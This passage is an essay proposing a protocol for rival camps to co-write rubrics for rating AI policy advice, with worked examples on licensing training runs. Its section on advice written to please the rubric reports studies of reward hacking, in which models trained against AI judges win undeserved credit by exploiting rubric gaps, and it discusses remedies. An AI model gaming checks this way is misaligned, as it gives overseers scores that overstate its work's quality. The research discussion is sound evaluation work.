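In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray (2026) collected 208,152 evaluations of AI answers on 20 controversial issues from 7,434 people. Stray counts an answer as neutral if people on opposing sides approve of it as much as possible and to a similar degree. For example, an answer with 70% approval from each side is better balanced than one with 90% from one side and 50% from the other, though both average 70%.

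It is encouraging that on all 20 issues, some answers won high approval from both sides, even though the sides disagreed strongly about the issue itself. But people can approve of an answer without examining its evidence, and an answer to a political question can set out both cases and leave the choice to the reader. The rent memo can't leave the choice open if the council has asked for a recommendation, so it will have to disappoint somebody.

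The other project has the detailed rules that an approval rating lacks. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes how senior experts developed standards of political neutrality in structured interviews. Each rule has a name, examples that pass and fail, and a test, such as swapping one term for another to see whether the verdict changes. The rent evaluators could likewise replace "recommends a cap" with "recommends against a cap" and ask whether they would still accept evidence of the same quality.

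*NewsBench* (2026) uses standards of this kind to evaluate AI answers about the news. Experts based the rules on norms from journalism, government and political institutions, and AI judges then applied the rules to new answers. The developers checked these judges against about 300 answers with agreed verdicts. This check measures reliability, meaning whether a model can reproduce those verdicts. It would not reveal a blind spot that the experts shared, because a model that copied them perfectly would have it too.

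## A worked protocol for rating AI policy advice

This protocol is a proposal for how two opposing camps could write a rubric together and then use it to rate AI advice. People have tried most of its parts separately.

Suppose a parliamentary committee must decide whether companies should need a licence for large training runs, the long computations in which an AI model learns from data. Over the next year it will ask several AI systems for about 20 memos in all, and it wants to know how far to rely on each one. Supporters of licensing say a regulator could stop a dangerous model before a company builds it. Opponents say licences would protect the biggest companies and push the work abroad. As with rent caps, the committee will never see how the policy it rejects would have turned out.

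### Choosing the people

Each camp sends two people, ideally one senior and one junior. Many participants told Isch and colleagues that a mix of career stages helps. Senior people have a stake in the dispute and make sure their side gets a fair hearing, while junior people are less committed to existing views and can help resolve conflicts. The committee should prefer people whose jobs don't depend on the answer.

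Each camp then lists five people it would trust as arbiter, and the committee appoints someone on both lists. If the lists don't overlap, the camps write longer ones. The committee should pay for the arbiter's time, because much of the work is dull. Arbiters told Isch and colleagues that they had to keep pushing busy people to meet deadlines.

Before discussing any criteria, everyone signs an agreement that specifies the deadlines, who will see which documents, and what happens if one camp leaves. Participants in earlier collaborations said such agreements served "almost as a contract". The clause on leaving can come directly from the protocol of Mellers and colleagues, which lets the arbiter publish with the side that stays.

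### Stating the other side's case

Each camp now writes the strongest case it can for the policy it rejects, and the other camp corrects it. The most detailed guide to this step comes from philosophy and physics, where many disputes have no decisive experiment. McQueen and Müller (2026), in *Theoretical adversarial collaboration*, published a template for such disputes in July. It has two roles, an advocate who defends a theory and a critic who doubts it, and five steps:

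1. The two agree on the theory's weak points, and on what argument would either answer the critic's concerns or show that the theory needs revision.
2. The critic writes the strongest version of the theory in their own words and practises defending it. The advocate checks that the critic has got it right.
3. The critic develops objections to that version, and the advocate checks that none of them rests on a misunderstanding.
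4. The advocate replies using only ideas from published defences of the theory. Steps 3 and 4 repeat as often as necessary.
5. The work succeeds if at least one of two things happens. The critic may concede that the theory survives an objection, but only because of a new argument that was not obvious. Or the advocate may concede that the theory needs a revision or an addition.

Under the template's fifth step, the collaboration succeeds only if the pair learns something well beyond the existing literature. If the advocate can easily answer every objection, the pair has nothing to publish. Neither person has to change sides, and McQueen and Müller think such a change is often too much to expect in a deep theoretical dispute.

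They developed the template while working on each other's theories. McQueen first defended a proposal that consciousness causes quantum states to collapse, and Müller questioned whether anyone could test it. With a mediator, they built a very simple case and found that the proposal needed far more mathematical terms than expected. They then swapped roles, and McQueen had to write the best version of Müller's theory before criticising it.

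McQueen and Müller say that the "theory" can also be a policy proposal. Suppose the advocate proposes a licence for any training run above a fixed amount of computation. The critic objects that developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computation, so dangerous models will eventually fall below the threshold. If the advocate finds no good answer in published defences of licensing, they might concede that the regulator must revise the threshold every year. The camps then have a better proposal and a criterion for the rubric, since a good memo on licensing should explain how the threshold would change. They should put the critic's preferred policy, such as making companies pay for any harm their models cause, through the same process with the roles reversed.

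The condition for success has a weakness, because the two participants judge whether an argument is new and not obvious, and they can publish only if they say yes. The arbiter could ask an outside specialist to judge this. For the committee, however, novelty matters less than accuracy. An old objection with an old answer may still belong in the rubric if AI systems tend to leave it out.

### Writing criteria that people can check

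The camps draft the rubric using six practice memos, three for licensing and three against, which will not count towards the final ratings. Each evaluator scores these memos alone, using the first draft of the rubric. Where their scores differ, they look for the wording in the rubric that allowed the difference.

Suppose one draft criterion reads: "The memo takes evasion seriously (0 to 5)." A supporter gives a practice memo 4 because it has a whole page about companies that might move abroad. An opponent gives it 1 because the page contains no numbers. The camps replace the criterion with five questions, each worth one point:

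- Does the memo estimate how many training runs would move abroad?
- Does it cite a source that contains this estimate?
- Does it estimate how many runs companies would keep just below the threshold?
- Does it cite a source that contains this second estimate?
- Does it say how much evasion would be enough to change its recommendation?

Both scorers can now give the memo the same mark, whatever they think of licensing. A memo against licensing can also earn all five points, because it can specify how low evasion would have to be to change its recommendation.

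Separate questions also guard against the common error of giving credit when an answer meets only part of a criterion. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) examined 53,447 cases in which an AI judge had given credit for a criterion and a panel of three stronger models unanimously disagreed. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer satisfied only some. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer didn't state, and in the remaining 29% it accepted material that was only roughly on the topic. Human scorers may make these mistakes less often, but single-part questions leave less room for them.

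The new criterion is narrower than the old one. A memo could cite two poor estimates and still get four points. The camps could add a question about how the source made its estimate, but they can't anticipate every way evidence can be bad. The scoring form therefore needs a space for serious faults the rubric does not cover.

After the camps agree on the criteria, each writes down its preferred weights before seeing the other's. They then negotiate one set of weights and use it to score the practice memos. If every memo for licensing scores higher than every memo against it, or the reverse, the camps should check whether those memos are better or whether the weights favour one conclusion.

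### Writing down what would change each person's mind

Each of the four representatives now writes an update statement covering a few findings that a memo might report and a scorer could verify, such as how many training runs would escape the licence.

Corcoran, Hohwy and Friston (2023), in *Accelerating Scientific Progress Through Bayesian Adversarial Collaboration*, recommend using adversarial collaboration to update beliefs and accumulate evidence on a common scale, even when no single study is decisive. For licensing, this means asking the camps to agree on how strong each piece of evidence is while they still disagree about the policy.

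Suppose both camps accept that, if licensing does more good than harm, there is an 80% chance that few runs would escape. If it doesn't, the chance is 40%. A supporter starts out 75% confident that licensing does more good than harm, and an opponent 25%. Bayes' rule gives their update statements:

| | Confidence before | If few runs would escape | If many would |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter | 75% | 86% | 50% |
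| Opponent | 25% | 40% | 10% |

The two still disagree after either finding, but they treat the evidence the same way. If the supporter has written that widespread evasion would reduce their confidence to 50%, and then during scoring dismisses a well-sourced memo that reports it, the arbiter can ask why.

### Locking the rubric

A dispute about memory shows how much opponents can settle in advance. Matzke (2014), in *Bayesian explorations in mathematical psychology*, describes an experiment on whether moving the eyes from side to side for 30 seconds helps people recall words. Three sceptics and two proponents appointed a referee and wrote an agreement covering the design, each side's expectations and the statistical analysis. They published the agreement before testing anyone.

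Two of their precautions would help the committee. They fixed a rule to test at least 20 people in each group and continue until the data were ten times more likely under one hypothesis than under the other. They also gave participants a second task, in which people are known to recognise a word such as "cat" faster after reading "dog". If that effect had not appeared, something would have been wrong with the experiment. As the sceptics had expected, the eye movements did not improve recall. The two sides then disagreed about whether questionable research practices explained the earlier positive results.

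The committee could set a similar stopping rule by deciding in advance how many people will score each memo, so that nobody can ask for another scorer after seeing an unwelcome result. The arbiter can slip in a memo with blatant errors, such as a budget that doesn't add up, as the equivalent of the word task. If someone gives that memo high marks, the arbiter has reason to distrust their other marks.

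The camps should also try to break the rubric before they lock it. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a method for repairing a rubric's defects before using it to train an AI model, and notes that other researchers test rubrics with deliberately bad answers. The committee could ask an AI system to write the worst memo that would still score 4 out of 5. If the result is a long list of sourced figures with a recommendation that doesn't follow from them, the rubric needs a criterion for the reasoning.

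When nobody can find another serious defect, the arbiter registers a dated copy. The developers whose systems will write the memos should not see the copy until they have delivered the memos.

### Scoring and keeping a log

The four representatives score each memo separately and quote a passage to support every mark. They send their marks to the arbiter, who reveals them all at once, so nobody can adjust a mark to balance someone else's. If two marks on the same criterion differ by two points or more, both scorers write a short explanation. A scorer who has misread the memo can correct the mark, but the original stays in the log.

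Some disputes will expose a gap in the rubric. Suppose the seventh memo recommends against licensing and takes its estimate of evasion from a survey by companies that are lobbying against licences. A supporter of licensing gives the memo 1 for evasion and an opponent gives it 3. The rubric has no rule about a source's interests, so both marks are defensible. The two camps agree to amend the rubric so that an estimate from an organisation with money at stake earns no credit unless an independent source confirms it.

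The amendment applies from the eighth memo on. The arbiter also rescores the first seven and finds that the amendment would lower the scores of three memos against licensing and one in favour. The committee receives both sets of scores, so it can see which side the amendment hurts more. The amendment may still be right, because companies may produce more of the evidence against licensing. But if five amendments in a row hurt the same side more, the committee should ask whether one camp is rewriting the rubric to suit itself.

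### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a memo recommends licensing and the rubric has two criteria, each scored from 0 to 5. The memo deserves 4 for its analysis of how licences would reduce danger and 1 for its analysis of cost and evasion. Supporters of licensing would give the first criterion a weight of 0.7 and the second 0.3, and score the memo at 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.1. Opponents would reverse the weights and get 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.9. With equal fixed weights, both camps would get 2.5.

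Now suppose each camp also shifts every mark by 0.2 in its own favour. Supporters then give the memo 4.2 and 1.2, while opponents give it 3.8 and 0.8.

| | Supporters | Opponents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own weights, accurate marks | 3.1 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Own weights, shaded marks | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Equal weights, accurate marks | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Equal weights, shaded marks | 2.7 | 2.3 | 0.4 |

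Agreeing on the weights reduces the gap from 1.6 to 0.4 but can't remove the rest. The weights add up to 1, so shading every mark up or down by 0.2 moves the total by 0.2 whatever the weights are.

The benefit also depends on the memo. The part of the gap that comes from the weights is the difference between the camps' weights (0.4) multiplied by the difference between the two marks (3), which is 1.2. If the memo had merited 3 on both criteria, that part would have been zero, and agreeing on weights would not have narrowed the gap. A joint rubric should therefore help most with lopsided memos, such as one that describes the dangers well and ignores the costs.

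The camps could also undo the benefit by shading their marks more. If each shaded by 0.8, the gap would be back at 1.6. The arbiter can check for this by asking a neutral person to score a few memos. If that person gave the memo 4 and 1, the arbiter would see that both camps were shading, and by how much.

The shared score of 2.5 is a compromise, and nothing shows that equal weights are correct. The committee should therefore see the separate marks as well as the total. If it requires a score of at least 3 before relying on a memo, this memo passes only if reducing danger deserves at least two-thirds of the weight. Elected politicians should make that decision, and they could not tell from the total alone that the result depends on it.

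### How a negotiated rubric can go wrong

Opponents who want to reach agreement may choose criteria that neither side cares about. Scores on the practice memos can reveal this, for example if all six get 4 or 5 for clear writing. Some basic requirements still matter, such as not inventing sources. The camps can make these pass/fail, so that a memo with an invented source fails and the other memos earn no points for meeting a minimum standard.

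Bargaining can also remove the most important criteria. Supporters may want to score how a memo deals with a catastrophe that has never happened, which opponents call speculation. Opponents may want to score the effect on small companies, which supporters call a side issue. If the two camps agree to drop both criteria, they could finish the rubric quickly, but it would omit the main reasons they disagree.

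To prevent this, each camp could have one protected criterion with at least 20% of the weight. The other camp could ask for more precise wording but could not delete it. A camp could abuse this protection by proposing a criterion on which only memos with one conclusion can do well. So it must first show the arbiter an outline of a memo that reaches the opposite conclusion and would still get full marks. The arbiter should also publish a list of the criteria that the camps dropped, because an outsider may notice an important omission.

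Some disagreements that look factual also involve values. Evidence can help evaluators answer "Would licensing delay useful AI too much?" by indicating how long the delay might be, but it can't settle how much delay is acceptable.

Richter and Steinert met this problem in *Can coercion in psychiatry be justified?*, an adversarial collaboration in which one author wants to abolish coercion in mental health care and the other does not. They planned to list the claims they agreed on and the claims they disputed. They ended up with ten agreed claims, six disputed ones and an unexpected third list of claims that both accepted but from which they drew different conclusions.

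For example, both accept that coercion can seriously damage a patient's health. Richter counts this against coercion in general, while Steinert thinks doctors should weigh it in each case. More research on the damage might not bring them closer, because they disagree about whether general principles or individual cases should decide. Richter and Steinert point out that others in each camp may not share their views in detail.

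The licensing camps can look for such disputes by asking what each would conclude if the other were right about the facts. Suppose an opponent says a six-month delay is too long, and a supporter says even two years is acceptable. If the best estimate is one year, they can agree on it and still give opposite answers. The rubric should score how well the memo estimates the delay. The committee can then decide how much the delay matters, with a short statement from each camp.

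### Advice written to please the rubric

A rubric that works well on today's memos may stop working if developers train their systems to satisfy it. In such training, a model writes many answers, an AI judge scores them against a rubric, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model can improve its score by giving better answers or by exploiting gaps in the rubric and in the judge's scoring.

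Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model in this way on medical and scientific questions. With a weak judge, the model learned to win more and more credit it didn't deserve. In medicine, the stronger panel unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria for which the judge had newly given credit at first, and 65% later. With a much better judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

A good judge solved only part of the problem. The panel preferred the medical answers of the model trained with the better judge on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it compared them without the rubrics. The trained model's answers were more complete, but the panel found them less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

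The rubrics are a plausible cause of the decline. About 90% of their weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only about 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. Mahmoud and colleagues did not vary this balance, so they have not shown that it caused the decline. The panel also consisted of AI models, whose preferences may differ from those of human judges. Still, the licensing camps could easily make the same mistake, because each will think of many things a memo should mention. They should deduct points for false or irrelevant claims as well as award them for good material.

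Another remedy is to vary which criteria count. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) left out a random 30 to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that a model could not rely on satisfying the same ones every time. They used a stronger judge to score the models on other questions. For the largest model they trained on science, the average score late in training was 57.4% when they dropped about half the criteria, compared with 50.4% when they dropped none. The score still fell 16.4 points from its peak with the remedy, compared with 21.5 points without it.

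The committee could adapt this idea by having the camps agree on 30 criteria and the arbiter draw 15 at random for each memo, always including the protected ones. Yang and colleagues tested random selection during training, not when rating finished advice, so this version would need its own test.

The committee should also ask one person from each camp to rank some of the memos without the rubric. Their rankings will reflect their opinions of licensing, but those opinions should stay about the same from month to month. If rubric scores keep rising while both people think the memos are getting worse, the systems are probably learning to score well on the rubric without giving better advice.

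### What it costs

The protocol takes a lot of time, most of it at the beginning. Suppose the four representatives and the arbiter each spend 40 hours on the work up to locking the rubric, then two hours on each memo. Rating a single memo would take 210 hours in total. With 20 memos, the average would fall to 20 hours per memo.

That is a reason to reuse the rubric, but the longer it stays the same, the easier it is for developers to game its criteria. The committee could keep the protected criteria and the weights for a year, and replace some of the detailed questions every few months.

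For one memo on a minor decision, the full protocol isn't worth the effort. The committee could instead ask one person from each camp to spend two hours looking for errors in it, and publish both lists. This would not produce a score, but each person would still check claims the other would rather not check.

### The missing experiment

Before many committees spend 200 hours on a rubric, researchers should test whether joint rubrics work. They could randomly assign raters from both camps to four groups. The first group would have no rubric, the second would use one written by a neutral expert, and the third would use one written by a single camp. Half of the third group would get the supporters' version and half the opponents'. The fourth group would use a joint rubric. All the rubrics should have the same number of criteria, so that length can't explain any difference.

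One joint rubric might be unusually good or bad, so several pairs of opponents should each write one. If a pair fails to agree, the raters assigned to it should stay in the experiment and use the pair's last draft. At least in the main experiment, raters should not know who wrote their rubric, because knowing might lead them to trust or resist it.

If raters state their opinions on licensing just before reading a memo, they may take special care to seem fair. If they state them afterwards, the memo may have changed their opinions. In the grading experiment that Education Next published, Quinn measured teachers' racial attitudes after they had graded an essay, and acknowledged that the essay might have influenced their answers. The researchers could avoid both problems by asking raters about licensing several weeks before they read the memo, among questions on many other topics.

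Each rater would read one memo for licensing and one against, set in different invented countries. The researchers would write two versions of every memo, with equally good evidence and opposite conclusions. They would have to reverse the findings as well as the recommendation, because otherwise one version's conclusion would contradict its evidence. For example, one version could report that licences reduced accidents in three comparable industries, and the other that they made no difference.

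Both versions would contain the same planted flaws, such as a comparison between industries of very different sizes. Science News' *Journal bias* describes an experiment in which more than 200 peer reviewers read a paper with either positive or equivocal findings. Each version contained five deliberate errors. The reviewers rated the methods section higher in the version with positive findings, although the wording was identical.

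Raters will probably miss most of the flaws. According to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*, a journal once gave 607 reviewers papers with nine major errors added, and they found 2.6 on average. A rubric could make this worse if raters fill in the form and stop looking for anything else. Whoever plants the flaws should therefore not see the rubrics beforehand. The researchers can then check separately whether raters found the flaws their rubric covers and the ones it doesn't.

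A joint rubric succeeds only if it reduces the agreement gap and raters find at least as many flaws as before. The gap alone could mislead, since it would vanish if everyone gave every memo 3 out of 5, and it could shrink because opponents had become less careful. Suppose that, without a rubric, supporters find two of the nine flaws in a memo they agree with, while opponents find four. If a rubric brings both groups to three, it has made supporters more careful and opponents less so, and the average is unchanged. If it brings both to two, the raters look less biased only because opponents find fewer flaws.

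The experiment also has to compare the average scores of the two versions of each memo, because a one-sided rubric can produce a small agreement gap. In the invented example, if both camps had to use the supporters' weights and marked accurately, they would give the pro-licensing memo 3.1. A mirror-image memo against licensing, with 1 for danger and 4 for cost and evasion, would get 1.9 from both. The agreement gap would be zero for each memo, yet the rubric would favour licensing by 1.2 points. With equal weights, both memos would get 2.5.

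The number of raters matters most for measuring how many flaws people find in a memo. With 400 raters in each group, half from each camp, and individual ratings that typically vary by about a point, the margin of error for a change in the agreement gap would be about 0.2 points. If the number of flaws people find varies by about 1.5, the margin for a change in the average would also be about 0.2 flaws. With only 100 raters per group, the margin for flaws would be about 0.4, or 16% of the 2.6 errors that the journal's reviewers found. Researchers could easily miss a real loss of vigilance with a study of that size, so they should say beforehand how large a loss they would accept.

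If the joint rubric does no better than the expert's, the committee could hire an expert and save most of the 200 hours, provided both camps would accept scores from a rubric they didn't help write.
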